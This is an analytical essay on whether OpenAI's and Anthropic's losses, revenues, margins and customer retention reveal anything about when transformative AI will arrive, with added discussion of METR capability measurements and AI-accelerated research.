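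In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, research as a whole might be only about twice as fast. If AI made half of the research process 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would take 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.85. Computer scientists call this limit on the overall speed-up Amdahl's law. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

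AI can speed up research without starting a process that sustains itself. Each improvement in AI speeds up work on the next, but the next may also be harder to find. If the gain in speed outweighs the added difficulty, each improvement takes less time than the one before. Improvements that take 12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7, each 20% less than the last, would take no more than five years in total, however many there were. If each took 25% longer than the last, progress would slow unless the company kept adding researchers and compute. We can't tell from a single doubling of speed which of these paths AI is on. In July 2026, METR researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a model of this feedback and asked whether it could be strong enough to sustain acceleration.

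Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who expects rapid progress in AI but no sudden explosion, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He bases part of his case on OpenAI's records of its models working on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, and July was no better than the average. A fully automated researcher would have to string together many such tasks over weeks or months.

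Adding more AI workers might not make up for this. Naam argues in a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that running many copies in parallel solves more problems sooner but does much less to solve harder ones. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, and their model suggests that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith discusses these arguments alongside a more recent one from Patel. In December 2025, Patel thought it very implausible that models without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. By November 2026, he was arguing that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI had suddenly become very good at, and that a similar jump in AI's research ability was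 coming.

Naam wrote in September that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR's report has since undercut that point, but his estimate of the loop's strength doesn't depend on it. However, his data from OpenAI end in July, and Anthropic finished training the three unreleased models between July and October. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that judgement. After its report, several forecasters moved their dates earlier. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with moving them earlier but warned that some were overreacting. He thought there was somewhat less than a 50% chance that AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027.

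METR's finding should move an estimate towards an early date more than OpenAI's losses should move it away. Young companies often make heavy losses in almost any future, but AI would be rather less likely to double the pace of its own development if transformative AI were decades away.

Even so, research automation probably wouldn't stay hidden from customers for long. Much of AI research is programming, and Anthropic has had the most success selling AI for programming. According to Hindustan Times, Meta and Microsoft have spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology. A model that could automate a laboratory's engineering would be worth a great deal to every software company. Sales might therefore lag behind internal progress only by the months it takes to release a model, unless the developer kept its best systems to itself. And a laboratory that automated its research in 2029 would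 have transformed only its own work. The economy would still have to change by the end of 2031, so the questions about how quickly firms adopt AI would still apply.

### Measuring capability directly

If tests can show what AI models are able to do, revenue is only an indirect measure of it, because revenue depends on prices, marketing, competition and the supply of chips as well as ability. People who want to know how well a program plays chess look at its rating, and they would learn almost nothing more from its sales.

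One such test is METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete at a chosen success rate. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, and by its rule of thumb, a five-point rise in the index corresponds to roughly a doubling of METR's horizon. Naam used this rule to estimate a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Model and tasks | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
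| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, METR's tasks | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, METR's tasks | at least 16 hours | about 3 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, Naam's estimate from Epoch's index | – | about 11 hours |
| OpenAI's models, its own research tasks, January–July 2026 | – | about 15 minutes |

AI capabilities are improving, and the pace may have increased. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures rose two to three times as fast for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as for other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. Such results are more direct evidence of when transformative AI might arrive than a quarterly loss is, so someone who follows them closely has less to learn from the companies' finances.

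The tests have serious limits, especially for the newest models. METR warned that 16 hours is at the upper end of what its tasks can measure. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the longest task takes about 30 hours. He had used another index to project Mythos's horizon at around 40 hours at 50% success, which is beyond what the tasks can measure, and 6 hours at 80%. METR's eventual figure at 80% was half that, so Naam's 11 hours for Astra may be well off too. The choice of success rate matters just as much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5's horizon at 80% was about the same as that of older models, and that the test covered only 14 samples.

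A larger problem is that tests may not measure what work requires. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. Naam's comparison suggests a similar gap. His benchmark-based estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, is about 4 hours, which is 16 times the 15 minutes that OpenAI's models managed on real research. He accepts that the two sets of tasks differ, so the ratio is only a rough indication.

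Direct tests make financial results mostly redundant for judging how well models do clear, checkable tasks. The tests help much less with long, messy work that no benchmark covers. A customer's decision to keep paying for a model after a year of using it for such work is evidence that METR's tasks can't provide, and it grows more valuable as models become too capable for the tests to measure.

### Which results should count against this view

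Someone who explains away losses, broken promises and weak sales can seem to hold a belief that nothing could disprove. Smith says that when he raised worries about costs and competition with current or former OpenAI staff, they dismissed them on the grounds that the company would reach AGI first. He compares this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward justifies a bet however small the chance of winning.

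The complaint is fair when it concerns a company's prospects. If any financial result is acceptable because AGI will make up for it, the accounts can never show that the strategy is failing. It is less fair as an objection to the forecast. To say that losses have a likelihood ratio close to 1 is only to say that they are a poor test, and a forecast can still fail better ones. But people who expect transformative AI soon then have to say in advance which results would count, and some of these should be commercial:

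- **Software companies give up on AI.** This would mean that experienced customers cut their use of AI for programming while prices fell and test scores rose. Programming is where the research loop needs AI to be strongest. Hindustan Times reports that some large customers are steering staff away from Anthropic towards their own tools, and that companies are capping what engineers spend. Use of OpenAI's rival product has meanwhile risen tenfold since early August, so for now customers seem to be switching and economising more than giving up.
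- **A highly rated model finds few buyers.** Suppose tests suggested that a model could do weeks of office work, and its maker offered it for far less than a salary with enough compute to meet demand. If few firms still wanted it after two years, either the tests would be misleading or adoption would be too slow for an economic transformation by 2031.
- **Real research tasks stay out of reach.** OpenAI's models might still manage only about 15 minutes at 80% success at the end of 2027.
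- **OpenAI misses its own deadline.** It aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. It would be making this mistake with inside knowledge, and about the very ability on which the research loop depends. A miss should therefore lower other people's estimates as well, unless the company had slowed down on purpose.
- **Automation rises but progress doesn't speed up.** If Claude led 80% of Anthropic's research and the models improved no faster than they do now, the loop would be weak.

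Each of these results is much more likely if transformative AI does not arrive by the end of 2031, though none would rule it out.

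## What the losses consist of

Anthropic's prospectus reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. It also shows that operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used over the same six months, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Using AI companies' losses as evidence about AI therefore requires choosing a measure of loss, and most such measures reflect something other than how well the models work.

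The table gives the main results in billions of dollars, with a minus sign for a loss. OpenAI's 2025 figures come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and its 2026 figures come from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic's quarterly net losses come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and its quarterly adjusted results come from The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

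| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating result | Net result | Status of the figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | −20.9 | – | −60.4 | Audited, leaked |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | 6.7 | – | −10.1 | – | Leaked |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | 10.0 | – | −10.9 | – | Leaked |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | −0.7 | +1.6 | −80.7 | Filed, unaudited |
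| Anthropic, second quarter alone | 11.6 | +1.0 | +2.2 | −66.3 | Filed, unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | +2.5 | −23.3 | Filed, unaudited |

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, dates from 26 October, and the company added its third-quarter results a week later. These interim accounts are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also carries the standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", so filing the accounts doesn't mean that a regulator has checked them. But investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, so Anthropic has a strong reason to get the numbers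 right.

OpenAI filed a prospectus confidentially in June, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), so the public knows its results only through leaks. Cape Fear Advisors says that the technology writer Ed Zitron obtained the audited 2025 accounts and that the Financial Times verified them. The 2026 figures come from a presentation to investors.

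Comparing Anthropic's leaked figures with its published ones gives some idea of how far to trust such numbers. Reuters, citing a leaked prospectus, put the company's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion and its net loss at $42 billion. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives the published figures as $4.59 billion and $41.9 billion. For the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz cited a Bloomberg report of $16.8 billion in revenue and an adjusted margin of 11%. The filing gave almost the same revenue but a margin of 15%. OpenAI's leaked revenue is therefore probably about right, but its adjusted losses could be off by several points of margin.

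### How a higher valuation becomes a loss

Most of Anthropic's net loss comes from convertible notes, a form of debt that later turns into shares. Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Amazon, Google and other backers lent the company billions this way. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and because they are still debt, accounting rules treat the increase as a loss.

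Suppose an investor lends $1 billion to a company worth $100 billion, in return for a note that the investor can later convert into 1% of the company. A year later the company is worth $300 billion, so the note is worth $3 billion. The company books a $2 billion loss because the note it owes has risen in value, although it has paid nobody anything and its business may be thriving.

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic booked $72.4 billion of such revaluations. By September the total for the year was $94.3 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Another $10.4 billion of losses came mainly from recording the assets and liabilities in its financing deals with partners. With the $1.3 billion operating loss, these add up to $106 billion, about $2 billion more than the net loss of $104 billion. Interest earned on Anthropic's cash probably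 accounts for much of the difference, since it came to more than $1 billion in the first half alone.

The $80.7 billion loss was so large because investors had come to think more highly of the company, so critics who cite it as a sign of failure have it backwards. If the loss is evidence about transformative AI at all, it only indirectly reflects investors' optimism, which the valuation already shows directly.

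The company's cash balance is a better measure of how much money it has used up than its net losses, which total $154 billion since the start of 2024. By the end of September it had raised $141.1 billion over its lifetime and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore used up about $9 billion of investors' money, or about $15 billion if the $6.2 billion it owes Amazon in convertible notes is additional to the amount raised. However, Franzen reports that some of its recent cash inflow reflects the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers.

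OpenAI's 2025 accounts show a similar gap, with a net loss $39.5 billion larger than its operating loss. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) note in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for Epoch AI, that revaluing investors' convertible interests reportedly made up half of OpenAI's net loss in the first half of 2025. Similar revaluations may explain much of the full-year gap.

### What lies behind the operating losses

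Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million became an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion because the company left out two costs: $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations, and share-based pay, which must have been about $1.1 billion to account for the rest. Paying staff in shares is a real cost to existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company, so the adjusted figure makes the business look more profitable than it is. It is still the better one to compare with OpenAI's adjusted loss of $10.9 billion. The difference between the two is $13.4 billion, though OpenAI may leave out different costs.

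Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributes the subsequent loss mainly to the donation charges and to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If the short-notice compute had been about 11% cheaper, there would have been no operating loss. Total compute spending was 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter.

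Anthropic says it rents computing capacity at short notice because customers want more than its existing capacity can supply. If so, part of the loss came from strong demand, since a weak product would have left it with spare machines. But Anthropic has an interest in describing its loss this way, and its revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, so a capacity shortage may not be the whole explanation.

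OpenAI's losses are harder to break down. In 2025, about 81% of its cost of revenue and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and one of its investors. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that research and development cost about $15 billion that year. If they are right, that spending accounts for most of the $20.9 billion operating loss.

OpenAI spent roughly another $4 billion serving people who pay nothing. According to PYMNTS, ChatGPT now has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. OpenAI earns only a little advertising money from the other 91.5%. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which partly explains why OpenAI loses so much more, regardless of whose models are better.

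### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

Citing unnamed sources, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the figure at $50 billion.

There are two explanations for the higher number. Mills says the figure restated OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method because investors wanted to compare the two companies. That method counts the full price of sales through cloud partners and treats the partners' cut as an expense. According to Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?*, which draws partly on the Financial Times, investors calculated the figure themselves. They had estimated $40 billion in August, then heard that revenue had grown by 70% and applied that growth to their estimate, which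 gives $68 billion.

The method of counting partner sales doesn't affect the loss in dollars, because Anthropic's method adds the same amount to revenue and to costs, but it does change the margin. If $50 billion by OpenAI's method is $70 billion by Anthropic's, and the same proportion held throughout the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue for the quarter would have been $14 billion by Anthropic's method. Its $10.9 billion loss would then have been 78% of revenue instead of 109%. The choice of method also matters for Anthropic, since nearly half of its revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

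Even the $50 billion depends on an unusually strong September. That annual rate requires sales of about $4.2 billion a month. The whole quarter brought in $10 billion, so July and August would have averaged only $2.9 billion. Monthly sales would need to have grown by a little over 25% in both August and September. That is possible after a popular release, and it would put August close to the $40 billion annual rate that investors had estimated.

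Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that people took the discrepancy as an admission that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders had claimed. But no customers left when the figure fell, and actual revenue for the quarter was about 50% higher than in the previous quarter. People should trust OpenAI's statements a little less if it supplied the $70 billion figure without making clear how it had calculated it, but not if investors misread a growth rate.

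### How a company can lose money on profitable models

Dario Amodei argues that a company's losses can grow even when each of its models is a good investment. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes at length from the conversation with Stripe co-founder John Collison in which he made this argument. In Amodei's example, a company spends $100 million in 2023 on a model that brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion on the next model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, and in 2025 it spends $10 billion on the one after that. Each model released so far brings in twice what it cost, but the company loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025.

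The general rule takes one line. Let C be the cost of developing the model now on sale. Suppose that each model costs g times as much as the one before, and that each returns r times its own cost after the expense of running it. Then the company's result for the year is

rC − gC = C(r − g)

The company loses money whenever g is greater than r, even if r is well above 1 and every model is a good investment. In Amodei's example, r is 2 and g is 10. The table compares the company in his example with one that spends the same amounts but gets back only 40% of each model's cost. The last row shows what happens if both companies stop increasing their spending.

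| Year | Spent on the next model | Result if r = 2 | Result if r = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $100 million | −$100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $1 billion | −$800 million | −$960 million |
| 2025 | $10 billion | −$8 billion | −$9.6 billion |
| 2026, with no further increase | $10 billion | +$10 billion | −$6 billion |

For three years the two companies' accounts look much alike, although one has excellent models and the other has models that never pay for themselves, because spending that grows tenfold a year outweighs everything else. An outsider who sees only the yearly loss can't tell which is which until spending levels off or somebody publishes enough detail to work out r.

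Amodei expects one of two endings. Models may reach the largest useful size, and the company then becomes very profitable, as in the last row with r = 2. Or models may stop improving, and the company writes off one very large investment before returning to its earlier size. Only the second ending would be evidence against imminent transformative AI. It would appear in the accounts as a low return on the newest and most expensive model, which is different from a large loss.

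Dubach points out that the argument assumes customers will value each improvement enough to pay about twice what it cost to develop, even when that cost has risen tenfold. And if a free, open-source model performs about as well six months later, the developer may not have time to earn its money back.

Running costs are a more basic difficulty because they can turn a model's apparent profit into a loss. Amodei mentioned them but suggested that they don't change the conclusion. A model that brings in twice its development cost makes a profit only if its gross margin is above 50%. At a 40% margin, a model that cost $100 million to develop and brought in $200 million would have $80 million left after paying for inference, and so would lose $20 million.

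### What GPT-5 earned

Sevilla and colleagues tried to measure the return on an actual model. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, so they counted all its revenue from 7 August to 11 December 2025, when GPT-5 was its leading model. They published the study in January 2026 and revised it in March, raising their estimate of inference costs and lowering that of marketing costs in response to new information.

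Their estimates for those four months were:

- revenue of $6 billion, from monthly sales that passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by December
- inference costs of $4 billion, on the assumption that these rose and fell with revenue during the year
- staff costs of $1 billion, excluding research staff
- sales and marketing costs of $0.5 billion
- legal, office and administrative costs of $0.2 billion

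Subtracting only inference costs from revenue leaves about $2 billion, a gross margin of around 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%. Subtracting the other costs as well leaves roughly nothing, even before OpenAI paid Microsoft its share of revenue, which press reports put at about 20%. The study leaves out that payment because sharing revenue with another company isn't a cost of running a model.

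Sevilla and colleagues estimated GPT-5's cost by counting OpenAI's research spending between the release of its previous leading model, o3, in April and that of GPT-5 in August, which came to about $5 billion. In the formula, r was therefore 2/5, or 0.4. At the top of the margin's confidence interval, r would have been about 0.54, still well below 1.

The $5 billion is the weakest part of the estimate. Some of the work behind GPT-5 was surely done before April, and including it would lower r. But some of the money spent between April and August must have gone into later models, other products and failed experiments, and excluding it would raise r. GPT-5 would have broken even only if its research had cost $2 billion or less. It stopped being the leading model after four months. At a gross profit of about $0.5 billion a month, it would have needed about ten months to recover $5 billion. Sevilla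 and colleagues think competition shortened its time as the leading model, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

The study cites a report that 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025 went to serving users who paid nothing. If half of the $4 billion spent on GPT-5 inference did, the gross profit on paying customers was about $4 billion. That is a margin of 67%, within the usual range for software companies, and it gives an r of 0.8. Paying customers were evidently willing to pay about three times what it cost to serve them. The low overall margin reflects OpenAI's decision to give the product away more than the quality of the model.

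Sevilla and colleagues still think AI companies could become profitable. Research for one model helps with the next, so charging all of it to GPT-5 overstates what that model cost. They expect inference to get cheaper and business contracts to become harder for rivals to win away, and they estimate that advertising could bring OpenAI $2–15 billion a year without any new users. They add that when a few companies dominate a market, they can often keep prices high. None of these routes to profit requires AI that transforms the economy. Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, though the study's main finding is unwelcome to both.

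Anthropic's second quarter of 2026 suggests that GPT-5 may not be typical. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit that quarter. Anthropic was also paying for its next models at the time. By the formula, a profitable company's r is greater than its g. If Anthropic's development spending was still growing, its g was above 1, and so its r was too.

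One quarter is weak evidence, and the formula assumes that models come in distinct generations, which they don't in practice. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) also reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, which may have temporarily reduced its costs. Still, Amodei's claim looks wrong for OpenAI in late 2025 and plausible for Anthropic half a year later.

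### Amazon, Uber and the cost of growing

Defenders of AI companies often point to other firms that lost money for years. Amazon, founded in 1994, reported its first full-year profit for 2003, after losing about $3 billion. Uber ran up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years and first made an annual profit in 2023. Sevilla and colleagues use Uber to show that investors will tolerate long losses while revenue grows quickly, and note that OpenAI's revenue was tripling every year.

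Both cases show that a company can lose a lot of money and recover, but not how likely recovery is, because people choose these examples knowing how they ended. The AI companies also differ from these two in ways that make the comparison too reassuring.

OpenAI's losses are far larger. Its operating loss for 2025 and its adjusted losses for the second and third quarters of 2026 total $41.9 billion, more than Uber lost in 14 years, even without the first quarter of 2026. The measures aren't identical, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. A company that needs this much money has far fewer investors to turn to if its existing ones lose patience.

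What the losses paid for also loses its value faster. Amazon could use a warehouse for decades, and Uber could keep serving a city once it had enough drivers and passengers there. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model for four months. Sevilla and colleagues compare such models to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly, so that a developer has to make its money from a model before a rival's model or its own next one makes it obsolete. OpenAI does keep its users and what its researchers have learned, so some of what it paid for lasts longer than four months. But it can't stop developing new models and rely on the old one for income, as Uber could largely do with its existing app.

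The third difference is how far a company can cut its costs when demand falls. Uber pays drivers by the ride, so its costs fall too. Anthropic has committed to buying compute years ahead, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Muppidi and Hirsch note that Anthropic can leave some contracts early, including one with SpaceX that it may cancel from 2027 with 90 days' notice, but it can't leave others early.

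These differences make bankruptcy or a rescue more likely than the Amazon story suggests. They hardly affect when transformative AI will arrive, except by changing how much money is available for research. Uber's long losses revealed very little about how well its app worked, and its eventual profit didn't show that the app had become a different kind of technology.

### Which figures could reflect what the models can do

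Much of what makes the headlines is irrelevant to whether transformative AI is imminent. Revaluing notes, matching donations, paying staff in shares and counting a partner's cut as revenue would produce the same accounting entries whether the company's models were brilliant or mediocre. The premium for short-notice compute reflects how well Anthropic forecast demand. Even the operating loss combines the return on current models with the cost of developing future ones, and the formula shows how easily that cost can hide the return.

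Gross margin is more informative, because it compares what customers pay with what it costs to serve them. Anthropic expected a margin of around 40% in December 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, it had 42% of its revenue left after paying for all its compute, including compute for research. Its gross margin was therefore probably higher than 42%, unless the cut that cloud partners take counts as a direct cost. A rising margin could mean that the models' work is worth more to customers, but it could also come from cheaper chips and better software for running the models. OpenAI's margin would be easier to interpret if the company reported paying and free users separately.

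Prices partly reflect how each model compares with its rivals. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 5% of second-quarter revenue. OpenAI has also been cutting prices aggressively, and in October it introduced a model at half the price of two of its other models. If every developer has to cut prices, the most likely reason is that several of them have models that can do the same work, and all of those models could still be very capable.

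Customer retention is the closest test of how well the models work, because existing customers have had time to find out what the models can't do. Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900, even counting those who left or cut back. That figure would be very unlikely if the models had disappointed most of their experienced users.

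But this average is weighted by money, and five customers account for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, so a few very large buyers could raise it even if many small ones gave up. Some firms may also have increased their spending because they hoped the tools would pay off, without yet checking whether they did, and many of them could stop at short notice. High retention among customers who joined in 2025, measured again after two or three years and separately for programming and other work, would be much harder to explain by enthusiasm.

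## Whether low revenue means low capability

Revaluations and research budgets distort revenue less than profit, and revenue measures what customers pay. Dwarkesh Patel's argument that models lack essential abilities relies on comparing AI companies' revenue with what firms pay workers. He wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that knowledge workers earn "10s of trillions" of dollars a year and that the laboratories' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or about 10,000 times too small.

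### The size of the gap

Suppose the world's knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, which is probably generous, since it is about half of what all the world's workers earn. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's revenue was about $1.7 billion a month, or roughly $20 billion a year. Knowledge workers' pay would therefore be about 1,000 times the two companies' combined revenue, a difference of three orders of magnitude. For the difference to be four orders of magnitude, as Patel says, knowledge workers would have to earn nearly $300 trillion a year, more than twice the output of the world economy.

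Patel's argument still holds after the correction, because a thousandfold gap is enormous. But the gap has been shrinking quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, a combined annual rate of $108 billion. The gap was then about 280-fold.

If revenue multiplies by k every year, a G-fold gap takes ln G / ln k years to close. The table applies this formula to the third-quarter figure. The last column assumes that AI sells for a tenth of the wage it replaces. AI doing all knowledge work would then bring in $3 trillion a year, and the present gap would be 28-fold.

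| Yearly growth in revenue | Time to match the full wage bill | Time to match a tenth of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 8.1 years (2034) | 4.8 years (2031) |
| 3 times | 5.1 years (2031) | 3.0 years (2029) |
| 4.8 times, the pace between the second and third quarters of 2026 | 3.6 years (2030) | 2.1 years (2028) |

Most of the choices behind these figures make little difference. Replacing $30 trillion with $20 trillion or $50 trillion changes the times by less than a year at any of these growth rates. Including other sellers of AI, such as Google, would shorten them a little.

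The price of AI relative to wages matters much more. Revenue of $108 billion is 0.36% of $30 trillion, which equals the share of knowledge work that AI does multiplied by its price as a fraction of the wage. If users pay as much as they would pay a person, AI is doing 0.36% of the work. If they pay a tenth as much, it is doing 3.6%, and if they pay a hundredth, 36%. AI is clearly not doing 36% of the work, so its average price must be more than a hundredth of the wage. But we can't tell from sales figures alone whether AI is doing a little work at a high price or ten times as much at a tenth of that price.

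### Why the dates are fragile

Revenue growth has changed so much within a single year that a forecast depends on which months it is based on. According to Futurum, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion that December, then multiplied by nine in 2025 and more than tripled in the first four months of 2026. Its quarterly revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third.

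Even the 47% probably overstates how fast sales grew during the third quarter. Revenue for the quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year. The run rate was $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion on 31 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. If the September figure is that month's sales times twelve, and growth within the quarter was steady, sales were growing by a little under 5% a month. Most of the 47% would then reflect customers Anthropic had won by the end of June. In October the run rate rose by 14%. Both companies would take about ten years to match the full wage bill if they grew at a little under 5% a month, or about three and a half years at 14%.

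Mowshowitz attributes the slower quarter mainly to Anthropic's models. Users disliked several versions of its Opus model and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, and Anthropic's data retention terms for its Fable model put some customers off. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and he expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. If he is right, part of the slowdown was a change in market share. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI's growth recovered in the same months as demand rose for its newer models and business products, which supports this explanation. Combined revenue is therefore better evidence about AI in general than either company's revenue alone. Understanding AI also raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is nearing saturation.

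Sales also depend on a steady supply of new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to an investment report cited in El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Many customers probably just switched from an older model and might have kept paying for it if nothing better had appeared. But extrapolating the revenue assumes a successful new release about twice a year until the gap closes.

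AI companies' sales to programmers can't grow to $30 trillion, or even $3 trillion, because programmers earn only a small part of what knowledge workers earn. Growth would eventually have to come from other occupations, and the trend in sales to programmers is weak evidence about whether models can do those occupations' work.

Anthropic doesn't appear to be planning for trillions in revenue within a few years. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said that a run rate of $65 billion was a third of the company's projection for 2028. That implies about $195 billion, or 0.65% of the assumed wage bill. Nolan reports that Anthropic has also made spending commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing. If that spending were spread evenly over ten years at the third quarter's ratio of compute to revenue, it would support sales of roughly $150 billion a year.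 Sales could be higher, since Anthropic can sign more contracts and compute should get cheaper, but a forecast of $3 trillion by 2029 assumes far more than the company has arranged to supply.

### How revenue can understate what models do

When prices fall, AI can do more work without bringing in more revenue. If customers use twice as much of a model at half the price, the seller's revenue doesn't change. Anthropic's third-quarter growth would have been about 52% without the $600 million it lost to lower prices and discounts. That is a small correction, but PYMNTS reports that OpenAI aims its half-price October model, GPT-6.1 Terra, at high-volume tasks such as data entry and invoice processing. If the price of clerical work done by AI falls that fast, AI could take over much of it without adding much to sellers' revenue.

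Revenue also leaves out much of AI's value to users. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week without paying. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked American users of generative AI how much they would want to be paid to give it up for a month, and the average answer was $98. From this, *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025) estimates that users gained $97 billion in 2024, when the main providers earned about $7 billion from such tools in the United States. People may not know what they would really accept, but revenue would still leave out most of the benefit even if their answers were several times too high. However, people also value free email and maps highly, so a large benefit to users doesn't show that AI can do their jobs.

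Shortages of computing power can also limit sales. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand and that paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. During a shortage, revenue partly reflects how many chips a company ordered a year or two earlier.

None of this makes it likely that companies already sell AI that can do most knowledge work. If AI could do a lawyer's job but was scarce, it would sell for close to a lawyer's pay, because law firms would bid against each other for the limited supply. Anthropic has been cutting prices while short of capacity. Competition with OpenAI explains the cuts, but if either company had such AI and too few chips to run it for everyone, it would have little reason to sell it cheaply.

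### How revenue can overstate it

AI companies get some of their money from their own suppliers. According to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google over the next seven to ten years. Critics call such deals circular because an investor's money can return to the investor as sales.

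This circular funding inflates the suppliers' revenue far more than Anthropic's. When Amazon invests in Anthropic and Anthropic rents Amazon's servers, Amazon counts the rent as sales. Anthropic's revenue rises only when somebody buys access to Claude. Even if Amazon and Google invested all they have promised, their $73 billion would cover about a third of what Anthropic has committed to spend with them, and the rest would have to come from customers or other investors.

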